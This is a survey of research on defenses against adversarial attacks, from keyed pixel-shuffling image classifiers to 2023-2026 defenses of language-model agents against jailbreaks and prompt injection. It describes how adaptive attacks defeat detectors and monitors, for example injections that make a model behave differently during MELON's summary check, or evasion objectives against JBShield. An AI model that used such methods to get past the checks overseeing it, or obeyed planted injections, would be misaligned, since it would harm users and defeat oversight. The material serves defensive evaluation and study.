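Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, wanted a key that an attacker could not approximate by training on the same data, so they used a transformation that does not depend on the data. Each classifier has its own key, which determines a random rearrangement of an image's pixels, and trains only on images rearranged this way. The 784 pixels of an MNIST digit can be arranged in 784! ways, a number with 1,931 digits.

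Their attacker knows the algorithm and the training data and can see the label for any input, but cannot see the key or anything inside the system. Li and colleagues, in their comparison of grey-box definitions, list the defense as hidden from this attacker, but only its parameters are hidden. On MNIST, the attacks caused errors on 92% to 100% of images with an ordinary classifier and on 9% to 18% with the keyed one. The attack images seem to have come from ordinary classifiers, so the test probably did not use what the attacker knew.

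Rearranging a whole image also destroys the local patterns that image classifiers rely on. This matters little for simple digits, but when two other researchers tried the method on images that no attacker had altered, it classified only 65.16% correctly on CIFAR-10 and 9.99% on ImageNet.

Those researchers, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification*, proposed shuffling pixels only within small blocks:

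1. Divide the image into blocks of $M \times M$ pixels. Each block of a color image contains $n = 3M^2$ values, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value.
2. Use the key to generate a random ordering $\alpha$ of the positions $0$ to $n-1$.
3. Rearrange the values $p$ in every block according to the same ordering, so that $p'(i) = p(\alpha(i))$.
4. Put the blocks back in their original places.
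5. Train the classifier on shuffled images, and shuffle every later input with the same key.

A block holding only the values 10, 20, 30 and 40 would become 30, 10, 40, 20 under the ordering 2, 0, 3, 1. The picture keeps its large-scale layout, so the classifier can still learn from it.

A block of $n$ values has $n!$ possible orderings. A 4-by-4 block of a gray image has 16 values, which gives $16! \approx 2.1 \times 10^{13}$ orderings. A 4-by-4 color block has 48 values and about $1.2 \times 10^{61}$ orderings, while a 2-by-2 color block has only 479 million, few enough for a computer to try them all. The length of the seed may reduce the number of orderings available, because a 64-bit seed can produce at most $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ different ones.

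With 4-by-4 blocks, the classifier labeled 91.55% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 89.66% under an attack that included the shuffling but used a guessed key. The longer paper by AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, added two more transformations. Bit flipping inverts half of the values in each block, so that $v$ becomes $255 - v$, and the key determines which half. FFX encryption, named after an existing encryption method, replaces half of the values with encrypted ones. With 4-by-4 blocks, FFX encryption kept 91.48% accuracy under PGD at the usual bound, the best result among the versions that AprilPyone and Kiya compared with other defenses. (With 2-by-2 blocks it kept 93.01%, but they judged 4-by-4 blocks better overall.)

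They also ran several attacks designed against their defenses. The attacker had the classifier's weights but not the key. The table gives attack success rates for 4-by-4 blocks.

| Attack | Pixel shuffling | Bit flipping | FFX encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try random keys on a batch of images | 4.45% | 3.82% | 1.23% |
| Improve a guessed key step by step | 3.70% | 77.76% | 3.27% |
| Add up gradients for 30 guessed keys | 1.70% | 1.58% | 5.24% |
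| Transfer from a model trained with another key | 5.07% | 1.49% | 6.41% |

The second attack swaps two entries of a guessed pattern and keeps the swap if the stolen classifier becomes more accurate. With 48 values, there are 1,128 pairs to try in each of ten rounds, or about 11,000 trials. Bit flipping has $3.2 \times 10^{13}$ keys, yet this search found one good enough to fool the classifier most of the time. The search works because a nearly correct key gives a nearly correct input, so the attacker can use the classifier's accuracy to see when a guess is getting closer. A good cipher prevents this by making a nearly correct key work no better than a random one. The number of possible keys is therefore a poor measure of how secure the defense is.

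### Attacking without the key

AprilPyone and Kiya cite the two tests from the 2019 guidelines and say that their key passes. But they assume that the attacker never sees an output computed with the correct key. Even in their black-box tests, the attacker's images were processed with a key the attacker had guessed. The assumption makes sense for one of the two uses they propose, an online service whose customers must supply the key. In the other use, a system such as a self-driving car holds the key and applies it to every image it receives. An attacker with access to such a system can submit an altered image, observe the result and adjust the image without having the key.

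The same two researchers soon reported this weakness in *Ensemble of Key-Based Models* (MaungMaung and Kiya, 2021). (AprilPyone MaungMaung's name appears in both orders.) They write that keyed defenses had been effective against gradient-based attacks but cannot stop gradient-free ones, which do not require the key. They proposed a vote among models with different keys and block sizes, and reported an attack success rate below 9% at the usual bound. An attacker can query the ensemble in the same way as a single model, so that figure depends on how thorough the search was.

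Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, then broke pixel shuffling without any queries. Their attacker has the training data and the classifier's weights $\hat\theta$, but neither the key nor any output computed with it. The attacker puts a small trainable network $h_\psi$ where the secret transformation would be, leaves the classifier $f_{\hat\theta}$ unchanged, and solves

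$$\psi^* = \arg\min_\psi\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[L\big(f_{\hat\theta}(h_\psi(x)),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data. The search adjusts $h_\psi$ until the stolen classifier gives the right labels. The attacker then has a complete model with usable gradients, runs PGD or another attack on it, and submits the resulting images to the real system. Rusu and colleagues call this a parametric bypass approximation.

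For pixel shuffling, $h_\psi$ was a single linear layer that initially left the image unchanged. Such a layer can represent any shuffle exactly, as a 48-by-48 matrix with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. The classifier works well only on correctly shuffled blocks, so its weights contain a lot of information about the key.

They trained their own classifier with 4-by-4 pixel shuffling, and it labeled 97.03% of unaltered images correctly. At the usual bound, transfer attacks from an ordinary network reduced its accuracy to 60.65%, transfer attacks from an adversarially trained network reduced it to 21.17%, and the bypass attack reduced it to 0%. The bypass attack also reduced accuracy to 0% under an $\ell_2$ bound, where none of the transfer sources had brought it below 69%.

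AprilPyone and Kiya's step-by-step search had also used the stolen weights and tried to make the classifier accurate. It succeeded only 3.70% of the time against pixel shuffling because it changed the guess one swap at a time, whereas gradient descent could adjust all the entries gradually. The low success rate was due more to the weakness of the search than to the secrecy of the key.

Taran and colleagues anticipated a trained "bypass" in 2018 but thought it impossible for an attacker who cannot see inside the system. Rusu's attack needs the classifier's weights, so it does not refute that claim. But it shows that a developer who uses pixel shuffling has to protect the weights as well as the key, and weights are a poor secret by both of the 2019 tests.

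### Adversarial examples that are too hard to find

Any defense that leaves adversarial examples in place and tries to stop attackers from finding them depends on that search being difficult. Ciphers also depend on a difficult search, since an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every key. Sanjam Garg and colleagues argued in 2020 that robust learning could rely on computational hardness. Rusu and colleagues found the theoretical argument convincing, but noted that nobody had built a classifier that relied on it for a practical problem like labeling images.

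Suppose, as an artificial example, that a classifier labels every image correctly unless the lowest bits of the pixels spell out a certain 256-bit password. The classifier stores only a hash of the password, which is enough to check a guess but not to work backward. Every image then has an adversarial version that looks the same to people, so robust accuracy is zero by the strict definition. Yet even an attacker who could read the whole program would have to guess the password, which could take up to $2^{256}$ attempts.

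That is a much stronger claim than Song and colleagues' report that PixelDefend was slow to attack, which concerned only one method. A cryptographic argument shows that any successful attack would also solve a problem that researchers have long failed to solve efficiently. None of the keyed image defenses described here came with such an argument.

Rusu and colleagues' own defense, LINAC, is meant to make the search harder in practice. For each input, it trains a small network to predict the color at every position in the image. A 64-bit key determines the network's starting weights and the order in which it trains on the pixels. After 320 training steps, LINAC gives the classifier the 256 values that the network's middle layer produces at each position, in place of the three color values. This roughly doubles the computation needed to classify an image.

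Random guessing did not reveal a usable key. The classifier was over 93% accurate with the correct key, but averaged about 30% across 100,000 random keys and never exceeded 57%. Other attacks did better. The figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10 at the usual $\ell_\infty$ bound:

| Attack | Pixel shuffling | LINAC |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from an ordinary network | 60.65% | 81.91% |
| Transfer from an adversarially trained network | 21.17% | 39.20% |
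| Bypass attack | 0% | 35.32% |

Under an $\ell_2$ bound of 0.5, LINAC kept 61.23% accuracy against the bypass attack. Under the $\ell_\infty$ bound, combining transfer attacks from 23 networks reduced its accuracy to 37.04%, nearly as low as the bypass attack did. Rusu and colleagues do not report how many images LINAC classified correctly under both attacks, and that number could well be lower.

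When the small substitute replaced LINAC's transformation, the classifier labeled 95.35% of unaltered images correctly, slightly more than with the real transformation. PGD then reduced its accuracy to 0%. The classifier therefore has little robustness of its own, and LINAC's remaining accuracy under attack comes mostly from differences between the real transformation and the substitute. A closer substitute might remove that accuracy. Rusu and colleagues wrote that LINAC hinders attacks but did not claim that the classifier is robust.

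### One key for each device

*Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023) proposes giving each copy of a model its own key when it is installed on phones and cars. Someone who takes apart one device may learn its weights and key, but adversarial examples made with them should not work on other devices.

Each copy of the model started as a public image classifier and was retrained on ImageNet pictures with pixel shuffling, using its own key. Full retraining took 15 hours on four graphics processors. LoRA, a method that adjusts only about 1.6% as many parameters, took 20 hours on one. A new key therefore takes 60 processor-hours with full retraining or 20 with LoRA. That is far more computation than a new cipher key requires, though a company could manage this for a modest number of devices.

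The attacker knew the design and had the public classifier and the training data, but did not have the target's weights or key. MaungMaung and colleagues ran AutoAttack at $\epsilon = 4/255$ on two substitutes, the public classifier and a copy of it retrained with a guessed key. They then tested the resulting images on the target.

| Retraining | Block size | Unaltered images | Images from the public classifier | Images from the copy |
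|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4 | 83.40% | 78.76% | 81.45% |
| Full | 16 | 82.02% | 78.69% | 79.58% |
| LoRA | 4 | 81.12% | 78.44% | 51.56% |
| LoRA | 16 | 79.71% | 78.96% | 0.73% |

The fully retrained models kept most of their accuracy. But the attacker who copied the defense did slightly worse than the one who ignored it, which suggests the attack on the copy did not work well. The tests did not include the bypass attack, which requires the target's weights, or an attacker who can query the target.

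LoRA made keys easier to replace but produced a much weaker defense. With 16-by-16 blocks, images made on a copy with the wrong key almost always fooled the target, so changing the key made almost no difference to this attack. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that LoRA does not adjust the first layer enough to capture the keyed shuffle.

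## 2023 to 2026: language-model defenses and the return of static tests

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. The attacker is the user who types the prompt. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in material the model reads while working for the user, such as an email or a web page. If the model is an agent that can send messages or make payments, it may carry out those instructions in the user's name.

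Developers answered with many of the ideas they had tried on images, including detectors, altered inputs and training on attacks, but they often tested them on a fixed list of known attack prompts. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, write that this is now common practice, and that developers who do run an attack algorithm usually take it from earlier work without adapting it to the defense. They overstate the decline when they call the state of testing "strictly worse" than it was for adversarial machine learning a decade earlier. Florian Tramèr, one of the paper's main contributors, had estimated that almost no defenses faced adaptive tests in 2017. The paper cites examples of static tests but does not count them. The examples do show a retreat from the standard that leading conferences had reached by 2020.

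### Why evaluation went back to fixed prompts

Text is much harder to search than images. PGD can make a pixel slightly brighter, but text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), and there is nothing halfway between two tokens. The best-known gradient attack on text, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), looks for a string $x$ to attach to a harmful request $q$ so that the model starts its answer with an agreeable phrase $y$:

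$$\min_x\; -\log p(y \mid q \oplus x),$$

where $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. At each step, GCG uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens for every position, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. By Nasr and colleagues' account, it takes 500 steps with 512 queries each to find a string of only 20 tokens. That is 256,000 queries, and the result is usually gibberish that a filter can spot.

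In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider it significant that people still find better attacks on language models than programs do. For image models, programs found better attacks than people did, so a tester could carry out a strong attack by running code. Skilled human testers cost money and vary in ability, while a file of old prompts costs almost nothing and gives every defense the same test.

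Success is also hard to define, at least for jailbreaks, because people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful, whereas a classifier's label is right or wrong. Researchers therefore often use another language model as the judge. Rando and colleagues describe several problems with this. Some judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. An attack may fool the judge as well as the model. A defense that screens its answers with the same judge will automatically get a perfect score. There is also no agreed limit on what the attacker may write, whereas there is one on how far a pixel may change. Companies update their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

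Success is usually easy to define for prompt injection, because a tester can check whether the agent used the tool the attacker wanted. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that simulates banking, travel, office and messaging tasks, works this way. But it comes with ready-made injections, and developers have often tested their defenses on those alone. Vague definitions of success therefore can't fully explain the return of static tests, and the convenience of a standard benchmark probably matters too.

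### Adaptive tests of defenses for agents

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defenses against an attacker with white-box access to both the agent and the defense. Against detectors, they searched for a string that would both make the agent use the attacker's tool and get past the detector, an approach similar to Carlini and Wagner's 2017 attacks on image detectors. Another defense rewrites incoming text in different words, which destroys an optimized string, so they added a second string to make the rewriting model reproduce the first. For a defense that rejects improbable text, they switched to an algorithm that writes readable strings.

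Every defense let more than half of the attacks through. A detector trained to recognize injections caught 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the adapted attacks on one agent and 10% on the other.

The study used 100 test cases and two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. The original injections were plain requests, while the new ones included a string optimized with knowledge of the defense, so the before-and-after comparison doesn't separate the effect of optimization from the effect of knowing the defense. On the Llama agent, the original injections succeeded only 9% of the time even with no defense, so much of the rise to over 50% probably came from optimizing against the agent, not from knowing about the defense. Running ordinary GCG on each defended agent would separate the two effects.

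*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of adaptive attacks that Google DeepMind runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. The attacker wants the model to send private data to an outsider, but does not know what the data will be or exactly what the user will ask. The attacker therefore optimizes one injection on many invented conversations, and the testers measure how well it works on new ones. A black-box attacker sees only the model's output. The paper uses "graybox", a term other work defines differently, for an attacker who also sees or approximates output probabilities.

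Shi and colleagues found that small changes to an attack defeated many defenses that had done well on Google's static test set. They also found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, because they also follow the attacker's instructions better. Training Gemini on attacks made it more resistant without noticeably hurting its other abilities, though they say this training is not enough on its own. They tested the model without the deployed product's further safeguards, so the results do not measure how often an attack on the product would succeed.

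### Twelve defenses and four kinds of search

*The Attacker Moves Second* appeared in October 2025, and Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They chose twelve defenses to cover a wide range of techniques. Against each they used whichever of four searches seemed most likely to work:

- gradient search, which is related to GCG
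- reinforcement learning, in which a language model suggests prompts and an algorithm adjusts its weights according to how well they do
- evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites the most successful prompts so far
- an online competition with more than 500 human participants

All four repeatedly propose prompts, score them against the defended system, keep the promising ones and update the search. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a large computing budget to test whether each defense works, not how much effort it takes to break. Like Athalye and colleagues in 2018, they do not consider a defense secure just because breaking it takes a few days of computing.

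| Defense | How it works | Search | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks which text to trust | evolutionary | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | evolutionary | over 95% |
| RPO | adds an optimized protective prompt | reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | trains the model to break off harmful answers | reinforcement learning | 100% |
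| StruQ | trains the model to ignore instructions in data | reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | trains the model to prefer the user's task | evolutionary | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | three detectors | evolutionary | over 90% each |
| PIGuard | detector | evolutionary | 71% |
| DataSentinel | checks whether a model can still repeat a secret | reinforcement learning | bypassed every time |
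| MELON | reruns the agent on a different task | evolutionary | 76% or 95% |

The rates are not strictly comparable, since Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each defense's original test procedure. But ten of the twelve exceed 90%, counting MELON's higher figure, and most of these defenses had rates near zero in their original evaluations.

Meta SecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed injections succeeded against it 2% of the time. In the same setting, the evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues compare defenses of this type to image classifiers that were trained on attacks prepared in advance and had failed in the same way.

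The results for the detectors favor the attacker somewhat, because the search received both the detector's verdict and its confidence score. Many real attackers would see neither. But the human participants got 123 injections past the detectors under the strictest conditions. Many successful injections read like routine office notices, and a detector that blocked them would also block much legitimate mail. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

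On a selected set of scenarios, the fixed attacks broke none, the evolutionary search broke 69%, and the human participants collectively broke all of them. A scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, so the human figure does not show that a typical participant did better than the search. The collective figure is still the relevant one for a system that anyone can attack. A developer who ran only the automated search could have called nearly a third of these scenarios safe.

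### DataSentinel and MELON

DataSentinel and MELON both rely on a check whose details the attacker is not supposed to know. They resemble keyed image defenses, except that the secret is a prompt instead of a random number.

DataSentinel gives a detector model a secret string and some incoming text, and asks the model to repeat the string and ignore the text. If the model repeats the string correctly, the system accepts the text. If it doesn't, the text presumably contains instructions that distracted the model. The developers trained the detector against attacks designed to evade it and reported that it missed almost none of them.

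An attack succeeds only if its text gets past the detector and makes the main model do a different task. Nasr and colleagues tested this with two tasks, judging whether a message is positive or negative and whether it is spam. Their attack made the model do the wrong task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense, and the detector never stopped it. The successful text redefined the task in ordinary language without trying to override anything, so the detector still repeated its string.

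A defender can generate a new string for every message, so it is as replaceable as any cryptographic key, but the attacker does not need to know it because the attack works whatever the string is. Hiding the string may not always be possible either. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) notes that optimized attacks can extract internal secrets from detectors of this type, and reports an adaptive attack under which DataSentinel failed 100% of the time. The paper's explanation is that the detector is itself a language model and has the same weaknesses as the model it protects.

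MELON runs the agent twice. In the first run, the agent works normally, and MELON records which tools it uses. In the second, MELON replaces the user's request with a request to summarize what the tools returned. Suppose a user asks for the time of a flight, and an email in the inbox contains a hidden instruction to transfer money. An agent asked only for a summary has no reason to transfer money, so if it does so in both runs, the instruction must have come from the email, and MELON flags it.

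The evolutionary search beat MELON 76% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B without any information about how the defense works. It tried many injections and found some that worked in the real run but not in the summary run. Nasr and colleagues then repeated the attack with full knowledge of MELON's paper and code. The search soon found injections that told the model to behave differently when it was summarizing, and the success rate rose to 95%.

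This is one of the few direct measurements of how much an attacker loses by not knowing about a defense. MELON stopped 24% of the attempts when the attacker did not know about it and 5% when the attacker did. That is a difference of 19 percentage points, so about four fifths of MELON's protection depended on secrecy. The result covers one defense, one model and one kind of search. The uninformed attacker could also test injections on the defended agent and see the results. An attacker with only one attempt might have lost much more by not knowing about MELON.

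Replacing MELON's secret would probably not restore much protection, because the informed attack depends on the second run using a summary task, however the request is worded. A defender could switch to a different kind of task, but there may not be many suitable ones, and an attacker could try to write an injection that covers several.

### How large is the gap between static and adaptive results?

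Many researchers now call any attack "adaptive" if it improves through feedback from the defended system, whether or not the attacker knows what the defense is. Both attacks on MELON were adaptive in this sense, but only the one that reached 95% was adaptive in the stricter sense used for image defenses, which requires the attacker to know the defense.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, compared fixed attacks with attacks that are adaptive in the looser sense of using feedback. They ran AgentDojo's fixed injections and six feedback-driven attacks against defenses that included PIGuard, DataSentinel, MELON and Meta SecAlign, and for each defense they counted only the most successful attack of each type. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones.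 On Llama-3.1-8B, it was 11.5 percentage points higher with adaptive attacks.

The two averages come from different test cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases. The adaptive attacks were too resource-intensive to run on that many, so they ran on 40, which He and colleagues call a "vulnerable subset". If those cases were easier to attack than the rest, part of the 20-point gap comes from the choice of cases, but a longer search might have widened the gap. Attack success rates against PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign reached at most 50% here, well below the rates in *The Attacker Moves Second*, though the models and attack budgets also differed.

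*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark that Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at ICML in 2026, uses a language model to attack an agent, read its response and try again. The benchmark tested the same scenarios with different numbers of rounds. The attacker succeeded in 0% to 1% of cases when only the first attempt counted, and in 8.3% to 19.0% with 15 rounds.

Some of that rise could come from repetition alone. The agent has no memory of earlier rounds, so each attempt is a fresh chance. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

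$$1 - 0.99^{15} \approx 14\%.$$

An attacker who learned nothing from the responses could therefore get well into the reported range. Sending 15 unrelated attacks to the same agents would show how much learning from the responses adds. However much this adds, testing with one attempt greatly underestimates the risk from an attacker who can make 15.

A larger gap appeared where researchers studied a single defense closely. JBShield detects jailbreaks from a model's internal activity. It computes one score for how toxic a prompt seems and another for how much it resembles a jailbreak, and flags the prompt only if

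$$s_{\text{toxic}} > \tau_{\text{toxic}} \quad\text{and}\quad s_{\text{jailbreak}} > \tau_{\text{jailbreak}}.$$

JBShield's developers reported that even a version of GCG tailored to the defense had a 0% success rate on Llama-3-8B. This version tried to lower the toxic score and raise the jailbreak score, but raising the jailbreak score does not help an attacker evade JBShield's rule. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, noticed that an attacker only needs to bring one score below its threshold. Their attack left the jailbreak score alone, lowered the toxic score and weakened the internal signal that makes the model refuse. It succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five settings, and 53.4% of the time in the setting where it worked best. Recalibrating JBShield with different numbers of examples did not stop the attack. As with several of the thirteen image defenses in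 2020, the developers had tested against an adaptive attack, but had given it a poor objective.

### Defenses against which adaptation gained little

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, object that the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* often needed a person in the loop, which makes them hard to reproduce. Their benchmark automates the process cheaply. A language model receives only the number of times each earlier injection succeeded, without being told which defense is running. It then guesses the type of defense and writes a new injection, with six tries for each goal.

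They tested ten defenses on five models. The table gives some of the attack success rates for agents based on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defense | Fixed attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

DRIFT restricts an agent to a plan based on the user's request and uses a language model to check for conflicting instructions. AutoDojo more than doubled the attack success rate against DRIFT, but the rate stayed low. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate rose from 0.3% to 1.5%. The Haiku result is weak evidence about DRIFT's effectiveness, because the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time on that model even with no defense.

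The GPT-4o-mini result is better evidence, though 6.4% is not the highest known success rate against DRIFT on that model. Ma and colleagues also ran four earlier adaptive attacks with the same small budget of six tries, and DRIFT was the only defense against which AutoDojo was not the strongest attack. DRIFT also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed, by 18 points on GPT-4o-mini and from 70.2% to 45.6% on Haiku. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAISED* that an agent that stops early or avoids its tools gives attackers fewer openings, so its attack success rate can be low because it is failing at its tasks.

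The most robust defenses restrict what an agent may do instead of trying to recognize malicious text. CaMeL decides the order of steps from the user's request alone, so text the agent reads later cannot change it. It also enforces rules, outside the model, about what the agent may do with data. ROPE lets the agent use a sensitive value, such as the recipient of a payment, only if the value can be traced back to the user. Progent limits which tools the agent may use. Rewording an injection does not change where an account number came from, so these defenses do not depend on the attacker not knowing about them. In AutoDojo's tests, Progent and ROPE reduced ordinary task completion by at most 7 points. CaMeL was the most effective defense overall but reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

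Ma and colleagues say that ROPE and CaMeL are immune to rewording only if their policies are correct. An attacker who knew the policies could look for a harmful action they allow. AutoDojo's attacker did not have the policies, so its results do not show how well these defenses would withstand such a search.

Attack success also depends on how much the user's request leaves open. Some requests name the action and every detail, while others, such as asking an agent to do everything on a to-do list, leave the choice of action to text that an attacker may have written. On GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded against PIGuard in 17.3% of cases with fully specified requests and in 54.2% of cases with open ones. Against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, its success rate stayed at or below 11% for every type of request. For many open requests, Progent and DRIFT allow the agent only to read information, which stops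 the attacker's action but may also prevent the agent from doing what the user wanted.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, separates the properties of a defense that can be proved from those that can only be measured. Each input has a trust level set by the channel it arrived through, such as the operator's instructions, the user's request or a web page. Combined inputs get the lowest trust level among them. Ordinary program code, not the model, then uses only these levels to select which task to run and to allow or block actions. Because there are finitely many levels, Shkolnikov could check every combination and prove that untrusted text can never authorize an action. The proof assumes that the operator labels the channels correctly and that nobody has tampered with the code, but it allows the attacker to know everything about the design.

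The proof does not cover what the model writes, so an injection might still distort an answer. Shkolnikov reports that, in new test cases with an unmodified Gemma 4 26B model, the defense raised the share of injections resisted from 27% to 94%. Under adaptive attacks, it resisted 87%. That drop is small compared with most others described here, though, like them, it depends on how good the attacks were.

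### How developers describe their attackers in 2026

Recent papers are often more explicit about the attacker than the image papers of 2017, but what they test still varies a good deal.

In *AlcaTRAz*, Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) propose a defense that inserts punctuation marks at chosen places in a prompt to disrupt jailbreaks. They distinguish three attackers: one who does not know about the defense, one who knows that some defense of this type is running, and one who knows the exact rule for inserting the marks. They tested only the unaware attacker, with 22 types of fixed attack on 33 models, and say they do not claim robustness against an attacker who knows the rule.

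This is much better than leaving readers to guess, and it makes the main result easy to interpret. Against people who reuse old jailbreaks, AlcaTRAz lowered the most common score for harmful compliance from 10 out of 10 to 2. But Reš and colleagues also rank it above three other defenses in 73.4% of comparisons, and results against attackers who are unaware of the defense are a poor basis for ranking. They describe an attacker who knows the type of defense as realistic, but they did not test one.

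The insertion rule could in principle serve as a key. It came from an evolutionary search over 50 candidates for 105 generations, so a company could run the search again and keep its own rule private. That may not help if a prompt that gets past one rule also gets past others. With image defenses, retraining a detector or autoencoder usually produced one with the same weaknesses.

Dhouib and colleagues also limit their claims to static attacks, which the attacker chooses independently of the defended model. They train a model to respond to a text containing an injection as it would to the same text without it. On AgentDojo, their method reduced the attack success rate for a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0% and harmed ordinary performance less than earlier training methods did. They note that this matches the robustness of SecAlign++, the training method behind Meta SecAlign. But Meta SecAlign's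 attack success rate rose from 2% to 96% under adaptive attacks, so a match on fixed injections is very weak evidence of how either method would perform against an attacker who adapts. The finding about ordinary performance is more secure because it does not depend on the attacks.

He and colleagues assume, much as Kerckhoffs did, that the attacker knows every technical detail of the defense except secret credentials. Their defense, RETA, trains an agent to reason about whether its next action serves the user's task. The six adaptive attacks succeeded on average 2.92% of the time on one model and 3.75% on the other. If each attack ran on 40 cases, as in their comparison of earlier defenses, that is 7 and 9 successes in 240 attempts. But they class an attack as adaptive if it observes the agent's behavior and revises the injection, which does not require any of the knowledge they grant the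 attacker. An attack aimed at RETA's reasoning step would be a harder test.

Some developers build a separate attack for each defense. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) compares detectors by giving each its own evasion objective and reporting the strongest attack found. Derya and Sunar did the same for their proposed replacement for JBShield. An attacker with full knowledge of the new detector succeeded 7% of the time, using 13 times as much computation. They suggest that evasion is difficult because the attacker has to suppress the model's internal refusal signal while keeping the pattern of that signal normal across several layers. Other researchers can test that explanation, but so far the 7% figure comes from the defense's designers. JBShield's developers had also tested a tailored attack on their own defense, and they reported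 a 0% success rate.

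## 2018 to 2026: the case for secrecy in deployed systems

Real attackers rarely have a model's weights, and many would not know how to use them. Some researchers therefore object that tests against a fully informed attacker measure the wrong thing. If operators guard their weights, limit queries and keep changing their defenses, a defense that stops only uninformed attackers may be worth having, and it may be sensible to keep it secret.

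### Attackers who use cheap methods

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product that someone would need to attack with changes too small to notice, but found no compelling example. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen to avoid detection, and their viewers will tolerate the result.

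Gilmer and colleagues also asked whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If attackers choose a method without considering the defender's model, their images follow a fixed statistical pattern that a defender can learn to detect. Some of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017 might still be useful then. Gilmer and colleagues also thought it could be unrealistic to assume that attackers know a social media site's model and training data if the site bans users the first time they upload a prohibited picture.

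Much of their objection concerns the perturbation bound, though, and dropping the bound helps the attacker. They drew a randomly oriented line across handwritten digits and submitted the results to Mądry's adversarially trained network, which had withstood informed attackers who stayed within its bound. A median of six queries was enough to cause an error. The attack used no knowledge of the weights, the design or the training data, so keeping them secret would not have stopped it.

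In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of what attackers do in practice. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients. A security company then gave them data from a working phishing detector based on deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 web pages, most of them unlike anything in its training data. The researchers looked closely at a few of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades.

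Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The researchers concluded that defenses that work only against attackers with limited knowledge have value, because such attackers are more common.

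This is good evidence that simple attacks are common and often sufficient, but it can't show how rare sophisticated ones are. The phishing sample contained only pages near the detector's decision boundary. If an attacker had optimized a page until the detector confidently accepted it, the page would not have been in the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues end their slides by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answering, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

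The evidence also predates AI agents that can write and test attacks, which reduce the expertise an attacker needs. Attackers may use simple methods because those still work, and a defense that stopped those methods would give attackers a reason to try better ones.

### What operators can withhold

Network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in a network's traffic, are well suited to secrecy. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders cannot obtain a deployed detector's gradients and that operators do not design these systems to answer outsiders' queries. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that attacks are especially impractical when the detector keeps changing.

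Many other systems answer queries, and keeping their weights secret is not enough to protect them. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only a model's final decision. Like the attack that finally broke ensemble diversity, it starts with a badly distorted image and gradually reduces the distortion. The paper describes using it against two models from the company Clarifai.

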